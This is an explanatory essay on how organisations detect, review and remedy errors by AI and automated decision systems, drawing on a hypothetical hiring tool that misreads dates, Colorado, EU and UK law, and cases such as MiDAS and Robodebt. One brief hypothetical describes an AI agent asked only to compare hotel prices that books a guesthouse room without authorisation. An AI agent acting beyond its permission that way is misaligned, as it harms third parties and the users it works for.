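# Investigating AI errors: human teams, response deadlines and communication with the people affected

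## AI errors, the people they affect and the steps from complaint to remedy

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, score borrowers and check benefit claims. Some AI systems, known as agents, also fill in forms, send messages and place orders on their own, sometimes on the websites of people who never asked to deal with an agent. When one of these systems makes an error, someone has to notice, find the cause, correct the error and tell the people it affected.

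In an invented case, an employer advertises a post that requires twelve months' experience and sorts the CVs with a screening tool from an outside vendor. One applicant held a relevant job from 9 February 2024 to 1 May 2025, which is more than fourteen months. She writes the dates as 09/02/2024 and 01/05/2025. The tool reads the month first, so it interprets them as 2 September 2024 and 5 January 2025. It records four months of experience, and the employer sends her a standard rejection.

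### What counts as an error

A decision can disappoint someone without being an error. A bank that lends only to people who will very probably repay must turn away some who would have repaid, and it accepts that risk when it sets its threshold. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish this accepted risk from a mistake. They write x for the true facts about a person, p(x) for the true probability of repayment given those facts, and τ for the bank's threshold. Given the true facts, the bank should lend when p(x) > τ. But it has only the facts on its records, x̃, and a model's estimate of the probability, p̂, so it actually lends when p̂(x̃) > τ. When the two rules lead to different decisions, the bank has made an error by its own standard.

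The applicant's rejection is an error in this sense because the employer asked for twelve months and she has fourteen. The definition doesn't cover bad rules that are applied correctly. An employer whose tool marks people down for their race may be applying its rule correctly, but an applicant still has good reason to contest the result.

The notation also shows two places where an error can enter. One is x̃, the recorded facts, where the error is wrong input data. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an employment status that has since changed, duplicate entries in a credit history and court records that belong to someone with the same name. The applicant's case is another example. Her CV was correct, but the tool misread the dates and passed a false value to the scoring step. She could not have known, because people usually see only what they typed in. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual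 Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, propose showing people the record and asking them to confirm it, a safeguard that takes little effort. It would work here only if the employer showed her the tool's "4 months" and not her own CV.

The error can also be in the model, p̂. A wrong inference from correct data is harder to spot than an error in the data, and much harder to prove. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient because vegan diets often contain little iron. The patient has thalassemia, a condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. Every recorded fact about him is true and the pattern holds for most people, but the prediction is probably wrong for him, and he needs some medical knowledge to show why.

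Comparing models can give a patient or borrower firmer grounds for requesting a review. Suppose a lender trains a hundred models by the same process, all about equally accurate, and thirty reject a particular borrower while seventy accept her. Whichever decision is right, at least thirty models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a general version of this bound, which assumes that her data are correct. The disagreement shows that her case is doubtful and is a good reason to review it, but it can't show that the model the lender chose is wrong about her.

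The difference between bad data and bad inference already matters in law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a state law on automated decisions, gives people a way to correct false personal data behind an adverse outcome, meaning a decision that denies, ends or worsens something for them. This right does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores". So the applicant could demand that the employer correct its record of her months of experience. The patient in Huang and Grote's example, if he lived in Colorado and lost a service over the prediction, could ask only for a human review, which the law requires only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

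An organisation can also misapply a correct output. If the tool had counted the applicant's fourteen months correctly and ranked her low for a warehouse job, but a manager had then used that ranking to fill a sales job, the decision would be wrong even though the software worked. Rerunning the model will not reveal this kind of error, because the fault lies in how people used the result.

An AI agent can also harm people by acting without authorisation, even if it holds no false record about them and applies no threshold to them. Suppose someone asks an agent to compare hotel prices and it books a room at a small guesthouse. The owner turns away another guest, and nobody arrives to use the room. Investigators have to ask what permission the agent had and why it exceeded it.

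### Who made the error, who used it and who bears it

Nearly every case involves three parties: the provider, the deployer and the affected person. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the provider as the body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Colorado's law uses the term "developer" instead. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority. The affected person is anyone who bears the result, whether or not they used the system. The EU act's scope clause, reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, includes "affected persons that are located in the Union", but Article 3 does not define the term.

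In the invented case, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The applicant dealt with the employer, which can see that the tool recorded four months but probably not why. The vendor can find out why, but the applicant has no contract with the vendor and may not know its name. The guesthouse owner is even worse off because she has no relationship with the agent's user or the company that built the agent.

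In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit score from another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked that company about her score, the one it gave her looked excellent, according to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, and the company refused further details as trade secrets. After several rounds of litigation, the EU's highest court ruled that a person must be able to understand which of their data went into such a decision and how, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

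Job applicants are now suing over the same gap in American courts. Large employers such as Microsoft and PayPal use Eightfold's hiring software, and applicants suing Eightfold say they could neither see nor correct the information it held on them (Fortune, 2026). The software firm Workday must also face claims that its tools screened out applicants at other companies (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). No court has yet found that either product made the alleged errors. Colorado has taken the modest step of requiring deployers, after an adverse outcome, to offer a simple way to ask for the developer's name and other details.

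### From detection to look-back

Handling an AI error takes several steps before everyone affected gets a remedy, and the process can stall at any of them.

The first step, *detection*, can come late, as it did in a British case involving a system that matched records by fixed rules and used no AI. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, compared child benefit claims with Home Office travel records to find parents who had left the country. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported that the records included flights people booked but never took. HMRC also drew wrong conclusions from the records about some Northern Irish residents who flew home through airports in the Republic of Ireland. A 2024 pilot had included an early check against payroll tax data. HMRC removed this check for the full rollout and wrongly stopped payments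 as a result, according to PublicTechnology (2026).

HMRC expanded the scheme through September and noticed the problem in mid-October, according to a minister's answer to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026). The Detail counted about 13,700 families who wrongly lost payments. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports that HMRC confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated in the pilot as ineligible claimants, but only 38% in the rollout. That drop might have alerted HMRC to the problem earlier.

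*Notice* means telling the affected person that a decision has gone against her and that an automated system played a part. Without it, she may not know there is anything to question. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), warns that people do not always know that they are subject to automated decisions. The invented applicant's rejection letter does not mention the tool or the months. She assumes that someone better applied, and may not question this for weeks, if ever.

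Suppose she asks, and learns of the "4 months". Her *complaint* now needs evidence, and Huang and Grote distinguish between having enough to trigger a review and having enough to overturn the decision. Comparing her CV with the tool's record should be enough to trigger a review. A cautious employer might want a contract or payslips before it changes anything, and it takes time to collect those and find out where to send them.

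*Acknowledgement* is the organisation's confirmation that it has received the complaint, ideally with a reference number and the name of the person handling it. It matters because a complaint sent to an unattended inbox, or to a recruiter who has left, can sit for weeks while the applicant believes someone is reading it. It also matters because legal deadlines do not all start from the same event.

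In a *human review*, a person with the authority to change the decision considers it from scratch. Colorado's law also requires that the reviewer is trained, examines the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The usual delays are a queue and then a wait for documents. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, list other ways human checks on automated systems fail, including late notification, too little power to intervene and outputs the human cannot understand. Reviewers may also simply trust the machine, a tendency known as automation bias.

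If the review goes well, the reviewer opens the CV, counts fourteen months of experience and reinstates the applicant, which may take ten minutes. The reviewer then notes "experience misread" and closes the file, but the tool still reads dates the wrong way round.

An *incident investigation* is meant to establish why the tool was wrong and who else was affected. An engineer runs the CV through the tool again, sees a start date in September and finds that the tool has swapped the day and month. The fault affects only some dates. Of the 365 dates in a year, 132 become a different valid date when swapped, and the rest either stay the same or become invalid. Two applicants with the same CV template could therefore get different treatment, which makes the errors look unrelated. The fault can also lengthen a job as well as shorten it. A job from 01/09/2024 to 09/12/2024 lasted three months, but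 the tool records eight. Applicants who gain from this won't complain, so individual reviews would never show the whole pattern.

The delay here tends to arise because the information is split between organisations. The employer holds the applications, the vendor holds the code, and other employers who use the tool hold applications that neither can see. Old records may be gone. Colorado requires deployers to keep the records they need to prove compliance, which may include version numbers, for at least three years. Outside authorities may take no interest, because the EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A misread date would count only if it qualified as such a breach.

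In the *answer*, the organisation tells the applicant what went wrong and what it will do. Organisations can lose time by holding the answer back until the investigation ends, even though the review has already settled her case. The *remedy* then puts her, as far as possible, in the position she would have been in without the error. For a benefit claimant, that can mean restored payments and arrears. For a job applicant, it means an interview, unless the employer has already filled the post, in which case even an accurate correction helps her very little.

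The last step is the *look-back*, a search of past decisions for everyone affected by the same fault. HMRC did this when it restored the payroll check and applied it to cases already under way. The National Audit Office found that HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of problems emerging but had not considered the effect on claimants beforehand. The auditors told it to set up an efficient way for people to prove their eligibility. In the invented case, the employer would have to rescreen every CV with an ambiguous date and write to people who never complained, some of whom applied months ago. A look-back can't start until someone has found the cause, so each earlier delay also prolongs the wait for people who don't yet know they were affected.

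### Where the disagreement lies

There are four competing views on how AI errors should be handled and by whom. The first is that a human should review a decision whenever the person affected asks. The second is that organisations should focus instead on fixing the system behind the error, because one repair can help thousands of people who never complained. The third is that outsiders should investigate, because no organisation can be trusted to investigate itself. The fourth is that software should handle most complaints, and that the law should require human staff only where they are worth the cost.

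They differ on whether human reviewers find the errors, how soon an answer must come, how many investigators it takes to answer in time, and how investigators and affected people can reach each other.

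## The case for a human review whenever an affected person asks

Supporters of individual review believe that anyone who gets an adverse outcome from an automated system should be able to have a competent person look at the case afresh. They do not need to show that people decide better than machines on average, because a credit model may make fewer mistakes than the loan officers it replaced and still be wrong about one borrower. They think the lender owes that borrower a review because the decision is about her.

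### Due process, individual circumstances and dignity

The due process argument began with government decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court said judges should decide how much procedure a person is entitled to by weighing what she stands to lose, the risk of error and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

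Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that automation was undermining these protections. In one of her main examples, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One rule denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that had no basis in law. A hearing does little to correct such a mistake if the hearing officer assumes the computer is right. Citron therefore proposed that systems record the facts and rules behind each decision, that agencies train hearing officers about automation bias, and that officers explain in detail how far they relied on the computer.

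Another argument for human review is that statistical models make predictions about a person from what happened to similar people. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, contrasts this with individual justice, which means deciding each case on its own merits, and argues that individual justice needs human judgement. For example, a doctor who talked to Huang and Grote's vegan patient could have learned about his thalassemia. A better model might include that diagnosis, but its designers can't list in advance every fact that might matter.

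The argument from dignity applies even when the decision was right. A borrower who gets a hearing and loses has at least put her case to someone who had to listen and give reasons. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They linked fairness to dignity and to having someone understand their situation, but also to their likelihood of winning. The study is good evidence that people want a hearing, but it did not test whether reviewers find errors.

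Researchers discuss human review as part of contestability, the degree to which an affected person can understand, challenge and change a decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed responses to the Australian government's proposed AI ethics framework. Respondents disagreed about what contestability involves, but they generally saw it as a protection for individuals and described a process much like an ordinary appeal against a human decision. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) takes a broader view that includes requests for human review, explanations, built-in safeguards and tools that let outsiders examine the system.

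### What European and Californian law grants

The best-known legal version of the right to human review is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 22, an organisation may make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, another law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

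The word "solely" leaves a large gap. In the invented case, the applicant can use Article 22 if the tool rejects her before any recruiter sees her CV, but if a recruiter glances at the tool's ranking and clicks "reject", the employer can argue that a person made the decision. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

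The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It allows solely automated decisions in more circumstances, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a recruiter who approves it without thinking should not exempt the organisation from these duties. Neither the British act nor Article 22 specifies what training, independence or subject knowledge the reviewer needs.

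Article 86 of the EU AI Act grants a right to an explanation but not to a review. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on most types of high-risk AI system, including those used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human took the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 does not. If a recruiter made the final choice, a rejected applicant could learn under Article 86 that the tool recorded four months of experience, but she would have no right to a review under Article 22.

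California's rules have a similar gap. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. A business must let people opt out of such a system or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. But employers don't have to do either if they use a tool only to assess whether someone can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer whose tool misreads dates could rely on that exception in good faith until someone discovers the fault.

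### Colorado's description of a reviewer

Colorado's SB 26-189 covers more decisions because it applies to systems that merely guide or assist a human, and its rules about the reviewer are much more detailed. The state's Department of Law published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and an interim draft on 6 October. The attorney general adopted a final text on 19 November, according to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. On 3 December Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final. A court order has put enforcement on hold while the AI company xAI challenges the law.

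The right to a review depends on whether the system "materially influenced" the decision. In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed two tests for this (*Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). One would exclude only outputs with a trifling or incidental effect, while the other would also exclude an output if independent information played a significantly larger part. Under the adopted text, influence is presumed if the system ranks, scores or classifies someone and the deployer looks at the output before or while deciding. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding had the time, expertise and authority to examine other substantial information, and did so. The rules therefore give employers a reason to look at candidates properly before rejecting them, because employers who can prove they did may not owe a review afterwards.

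If the presumption stands, the affected person can ask for a review. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), another firm's guide for employers, describe the reviewer that the August draft required:

- The reviewer did not make the original decision and, whenever feasible, does not work under the person who did.
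- The reviewer understands the subject well enough for the harm at stake. A review of a refused medical treatment would need more expertise than a review of a refused discount.
- The reviewer has documented training in making accurate and objective decisions, and in the information that the system considered.
- The reviewer has the authority to approve, change or override the decision.
- Senior managers may not steer the reviewer, and the employer may not retaliate.
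- The reviewer does not use AI to help with the review.

These conditions address different ways a review can become a formality. A manager who reviews her own decision has a reason to defend it, and so does her assistant. A reviewer who does not know what data the tool used cannot tell which facts to check. The ban on AI is meant to stop one system from confirming another's mistake, although people who want software to handle most complaints dispute it. The department revised the August draft before adopting the rules, so the details may have changed, but Staney reports that the adopted text keeps the ban.

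Business groups objected to much of this. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed some of the October changes but argued that several provisions still went beyond the statute or were unworkable. Even so, Crenshaw counted human review among the highest-impact obligations and suggested that it come first if the state phased in the rules.

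Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law on companies that assign work such as rides and deliveries through apps, requires platforms to have enough people to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. These people must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including to override a decision. The article also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing it, because a reviewer who often overrules a profitable system may become unpopular with her employer. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

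The directive applies these requirements to staff who monitor the system all the time, while Colorado's reviewer starts work when someone asks for a review. Colorado is more specific about the reviewer's independence from the first decision-maker, but the directive is clearer that an organisation must employ enough people. Staffing matters because even excellent reviewers can't help people whose requests they haven't reached.

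### What the person must learn before she can object

People will find a right to review hard to use if they don't know what went wrong. Colorado's law requires deployers to send an explanation after every adverse outcome that a system materially influenced, whether or not the person asks for one. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires the explanation to state what the deployer decided, when the decision takes effect, why the deployer used the system, and what part the system and any human reviewers played. The explanation must also give the principal reasons, and a reference to "internal standards" is not specific enough.

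The draft is stricter about inferences and scores. A deployer that relied on an inference about someone must identify the inference and the personal data behind it, and one that relied on a score must disclose it. For example, if a tenant has to pay a larger deposit because a system rated her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, the landlord must tell her the rating and that it came from her rental history and credit score. Fisher Phillips adds that a deployer must also name any fact that triggered an automatic denial and any information missing from the application.

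A deployer that cannot give the principal reasons for a decision would break the rules. Fisher Phillips concludes that employers could not use a tool for Colorado decisions if its vendor can't explain individual results. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, but it gives the provider a commercial reason to make its system explainable.

One of the draft's examples shows how an explanation can still fall short. The department considers it specific enough to say that a decision was based on "credit score and length of employment". An employer following that model could tell the invented applicant that it rejected her because of her length of relevant experience. She knows she has fourteen months, so she might conclude that other applicants had more.

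Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, raised this problem in a comment on the October draft, which Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises. Thornhill argues that people need the actual grounds for a decision, because a category of data gives them nothing to investigate. In the comment's example, an applicant has four recorded months of experience against a requirement of twelve, the same figures as in the invented case. Someone who knows those figures can question the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the inference it drew. Thornhill also wants deployers to give their own reasons for acting on an output, separately from the factors that produced it. Those reasons would reveal that the manager in the earlier example used a warehouse ranking to fill a sales job.

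### The review applied to the rejected applicant

Suppose the employer is in Denver and its letter gives the figure of four months. The applicant sees that something is wrong and follows a labelled link to the instructions for requesting a review. Under the August draft, the request process must let her say why she wants a review, identify the information she disputes and add evidence. She explains that she wrote the day before the month, and she attaches her contract.

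The request goes to a recruiter from another team who knows the post and knows that the tool calculates experience from dates. The recruiter checks the CV against the contract and reinstates the application. The answer has to address the applicant's evidence, not just explain how the tool works in general. The employer also keeps a record of who did the review, when, what evidence they had, whether they overrode the tool and why.

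If the letter had mentioned only "length of relevant experience", the applicant might have asked for a review without giving grounds. The reviewer, used to American dates, would probably read 09/02/2024 as 2 September, as the tool did, and confirm the rejection. Even an independent, well-trained reviewer can repeat a tool's error by making the same assumption that was built into the tool. Only the applicant knows which date format she used, so her chance to explain matters as much as the reviewer's qualifications.

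She also needs the job to be open when the review ends. The August draft required deployers to delay the adverse outcome during the review where possible. Fisher Phillips calls this the most disruptive requirement for employers, because one request could delay a hire by about two months.

In the draft, correcting her record is a separate process from human review. If she asked only for a correction, the employer might change "4 months" to "14 months" without reconsidering the rejection, so a careful applicant would request both.

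### How cost limits the right

Colorado's statute requires a review only where it is "commercially reasonable", a limit that could exclude many people. According to Byte Back, the August draft rules list factors for judging this, including how serious and reversible the harm is, how large the deployer is and whether qualified reviewers are available. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable when someone faces the severe and irreversible loss of a basic human need, such as housing. In its *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026), SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, asked the state to limit basic human needs to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to make clear that the category does not cover lending decisions.

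A single job rejection would probably not qualify for the presumption. The applicant would still have a good claim against a large employer, which must prove with specific evidence that a review is unreasonable. That would be hard for an employer that already has a human resources department. A workshop where only the manager understands the job would have a better case for refusing.

The due process argument for review is compatible with a cost limit, because *Mathews v. Eldridge* weighs the cost of a safeguard against its benefits. Such a limit is harder to justify if review is meant to protect dignity, since an applicant's right to a hearing would then depend on the size of the company that rejected her.

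If an employer refuses a review without good reason, the applicant has little power to force one under this law. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the act, the attorney general enforces it, and individuals gain no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give the organisation notice and, if the violation can be corrected, a chance to correct it before taking action.

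### The people who never ask

Critics object that a review on request helps only those who request one. Many people won't ask, because they don't understand the letter, lack the time or documents, or assume they will lose. Those who do ask are likely to be better educated and more confident than those who don't. Reinstating one applicant also doesn't help the others whose dates the tool misread.

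Supporters reply that a person with a valid complaint should not have to wait until the organisation has repaired its whole system. A job applicant, for example, needs an interview before the employer fills the post, and the vendor may take months to find the fault. Supporters can also point out that Colorado requires an explanation for everyone with an adverse outcome that the system materially influenced, so people learn the reasons without first having to suspect an error. If many people ignore the explanation letters, the state can require clearer ones and make reviews easier to request.

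They also reply that individual cases reveal faults in the system. Citron made a version of this argument about *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Examining a program's code may look too expensive if a court counts only the benefit to one claimant, but the same faulty rule may affect thousands of others, and the court should count them too. Neither Citron nor Alfrink and colleagues treat individual review as enough on its own. Citron also wanted agencies to test their software, and Alfrink and colleagues include continuing quality checks and outside oversight.

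The first reply is convincing, because fixing the tool next year would not get the applicant her interview this month. The argument that reviews reveal wider faults is weaker, because it depends on what the organisation does with the results. Colorado's review file would record that the tool had misread a date, but each file covers only one decision, and an employer could collect hundreds without comparing them or telling the vendor.

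## The case for investigating the system behind the error

Faulty software makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise, whereas a tired recruiter might misread one CV and read the next one correctly. One confirmed software error is therefore evidence that other people may have been affected, including some who have not complained. Supporters of system-level investigation conclude that an organisation making many automated decisions needs a standing team to look for the cause and for everyone else affected.

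### Why case-by-case review leaves the cause in place

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Green doubts that people can provide the oversight these policies require, but two of the criticisms hold even if reviewers are good. First, if review is available only on request, the harmed person has to do the work of seeking it. Second, an official who approves a bad output tends to take the blame, although someone more senior chose the software and set the caseload.

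Green's remedy, institutional oversight, applies mostly before a system goes live. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its plan for human oversight works, and submit both to public review. This puts responsibility on the institution that chose the system, though it doesn't provide for an investigation team. Supporters of standing investigation teams apply the same principle after launch.

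Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a fuller account of what investigators should look for. Her model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels of control in the model: regulators constrain organisations, managers constrain operations and operators constrain the technical process. Instructions pass down through these levels and feedback passes back up. In this model, accidents happen when a safety constraint is missing or nobody enforces it, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late.

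The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that accidents can happen even when no component breaks. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this idea to AI and treats safety as a property of the software, the people and the institutions together, so testing the model alone can't establish that a system is safe.

In the hiring case, feedback stays in the employer's review files and never reaches the vendor. Correcting how the tool reads dates would fix this fault, but the next one could go unnoticed for just as long.

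Investigators using CAST, Leveson's method, look for why people acted as they did instead of whom to blame. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list what they record for each part of the system: its safety responsibilities, the unsafe actions that occurred, and the circumstances and mistaken beliefs that contributed to them. Suppose the recruiter had two days to sort 400 applications, believed that the tool read dates as applicants write them, and rejected the applicant without opening her CV. An employer that concluded only that the recruiter didn't check would send the recruiter on a course and keep the two-day deadline.

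A reporting system does not guarantee that anyone learns from it. Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, found that harmful events recur in healthcare because incident reporting leaves their causes in place, and that in-depth analyses often blame frontline staff. Little direct evidence exists about AI teams. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries on AI incidents and classified the responses reported in the press, but they did not test whether any response reduced harm. Better evidence comes from two governments that eventually reviewed their own decisions.

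### What look-backs found in Michigan and Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 to catch benefit fraud. It used fixed rules, not machine learning. One rule spread a claimant's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked in January and honestly claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden wages. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer in time, the system could record fraud without any official looking at the case. The state could then demand the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

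The agency stopped letting the computer decide cases alone in August 2015 and later re-examined its past findings under pressure from a lawsuit. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported the results in 2018. The computer alone had decided 40,195 cases, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Officials had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false.

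Complaints could not have revealed errors on this scale, because claimants who never saw the questionnaire or the decision could not appeal in time. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refunds or wages. The 44% figure also shows how a review of past cases can be too narrow. If Michigan had re-examined only the fully automated cases, it would have missed nearly 10,000 false findings that officials had taken part in.

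Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, made a similar mistake with annual income. It divided a person's yearly earnings by 26 and assumed that she had earned that amount every fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would be treated as earning A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including the months when she truthfully reported earning nothing. The scheme could then demand repayment of benefits she was entitled to.

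The government searched its records for debts based on averaging, whether or not the person had complained. In 2020 it announced refunds for 470,000 debts. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, the court said the government had unlawfully demanded more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid at least some of the money.

Individual appeals had already revealed the problem. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reheard welfare decisions, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department accepted such rulings for the people who had appealed and did not challenge them in court, but it kept using averages for everyone else until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, also found that government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging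 might be unlawful. The software worked as its designers intended, so checking the code would not have found the fault.

Both cases are evidence that complaints reach only a fraction of the people affected. They are weaker evidence that an internal team would do better, because litigation forced both governments to act. In Australia, people inside the government knew about the legal problem, and the scheme continued anyway. A team that could find a cause but had no power to stop the system would face the same problem.

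### Who does the work

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls on organisations to assign clear responsibility for switching off systems that behave outside their intended use, and to communicate with affected communities about incidents. Organisations choose who does this work. The hiring case would need six roles, although a small employer might have to combine some of them.

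The lead decides what to investigate and can suspend the tool. They shouldn't need permission from the head of recruitment, whose targets may depend on the tool, and should report to someone above that department. The lead also decides when the investigation is finished. Otherwise, it tends to end when people get busy with other work.

The engineer finds out how the tool turned fourteen months into four. Because the vendor holds the code, the employer's contract should require the vendor to supply an engineer and the relevant records. Hospitals face a similar problem. A 2025 report on health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, listed by the safety research group MIT PSAS, recommended new oversight roles, more active monitoring and better coordination with vendors.

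While the engineer studies the tool, a data analyst searches past applications for others it misread. The analyst needs access to the employer's records and some knowledge of statistics, but not the vendor's code. A domain expert, here an experienced recruiter, judges which of the tool's answers are right. The expert might notice that the tool correctly counts an internship as four months but wrongly treats it as irrelevant to the job.

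The lawyer works out what the organisation must report and preserve, and checks whether the rule itself is lawful. Robodebt shows why that check should be part of the investigation from the start. Finally, a named contact tells the people affected what the team has found and brings their evidence back to the team. In the hiring case, the contact could settle a technical question with one email asking the applicant which way round she writes dates.

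Some of these jobs conflict. The engineer who wrote the date code can explain it but should not certify the repair, because anyone who misunderstood the problem the first time may test for the wrong thing. The lawyer who defends the employer against claims should not control what the contact tells applicants, because an honest explanation might help an applicant sue and a defence lawyer has a professional reason to withhold it. Reviewers who confirmed the tool's rejections should not decide whether their reviews were adequate.

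### How an investigation proceeds

The team first saves the original CV, the record the tool extracted from it, the score, the threshold, the software version and its settings, and the log of who rejected the applicant and when. Vendors update their products, sometimes without telling customers, so the version that scored the CV may no longer exist a month later. If a language model reads the CVs, the team also needs the prompt, the exact instructions the model received.

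The next step is to contain the harm. The lead could suspend the tool, stop it from rejecting anyone automatically, or send every CV with a numerical date to a recruiter. The third option lets hiring continue, but it is risky at this stage because it relies on a guess about the cause. Containment also includes limiting the consequences of past errors. The employer could hold posts open, just as a benefits agency could pause debt collection.

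The engineer then tries to reproduce the error on a copy of the same version. One run may be enough with ordinary software, but a language model can give different answers to the same input, so the engineer has to repeat the test many times and record how often the error appears. If the tool misreads the CV in 15 runs out of 100, a single run would probably miss the error.

Reproducing the error doesn't establish its cause. The tool might have swapped the day and month, ignored work before a certain date, or misread the layout of the CV. The engineer tests these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the count rises to fourteen when the dates are written as "9 February 2024" and "1 May 2025", the layout probably isn't the cause. To detect a swap, the engineer needs dates that give a different length when the day and month are reversed. A job from 03/04/2023 to 05/06/2024 lasts fourteen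 months either way, so an engineer who tried only that CV would conclude that the tool worked.

Once the team knows the cause, the analyst can estimate how many other people it affected. Swapping the day and month changes 132 of the 365 dates in a year, so the chance that it changes at least one of two randomly chosen dates is 1 − (233/365)², or about 59%. This is a first estimate of the share affected among CVs that list one job and put the day first. The real share is probably higher, because many jobs start on the first of the month, and that date is ambiguous in every month except January.

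The analyst then reruns the stored applications with the correct dates and lists everyone whose count crosses the twelve-month threshold. Checking a random sample of the remaining rejections by hand would show whether the search missed anyone. Some people on the list will have gained interviews because of the fault. Withdrawing those interviews would harm people who did nothing wrong, so the lead and the lawyer should decide what to do before the contact writes to anyone.

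Having applicants choose the month from a menu would remove the ambiguity. This is a better repair than making the tool read the day first, which would break it for American applicants, who write the month first. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from technological disasters, explains that under STAMP, eliminating a hazard through redesign is preferable to adding controls that help a system recover from it. A memo telling recruiters to watch out for dates would be weaker than either.

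Someone other than the original engineer tests the repair by rerunning the old cases and trying new ones, including American CVs, two-digit years and dates that begin with the year. The team also monitors live decisions for several months. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), from the European safety association ESReDA, lists stopping at direct causes and failing to evaluate corrective actions among the symptoms of an organisation that does not learn. The employer should therefore also check whether complaints about the tool now reach the vendor.

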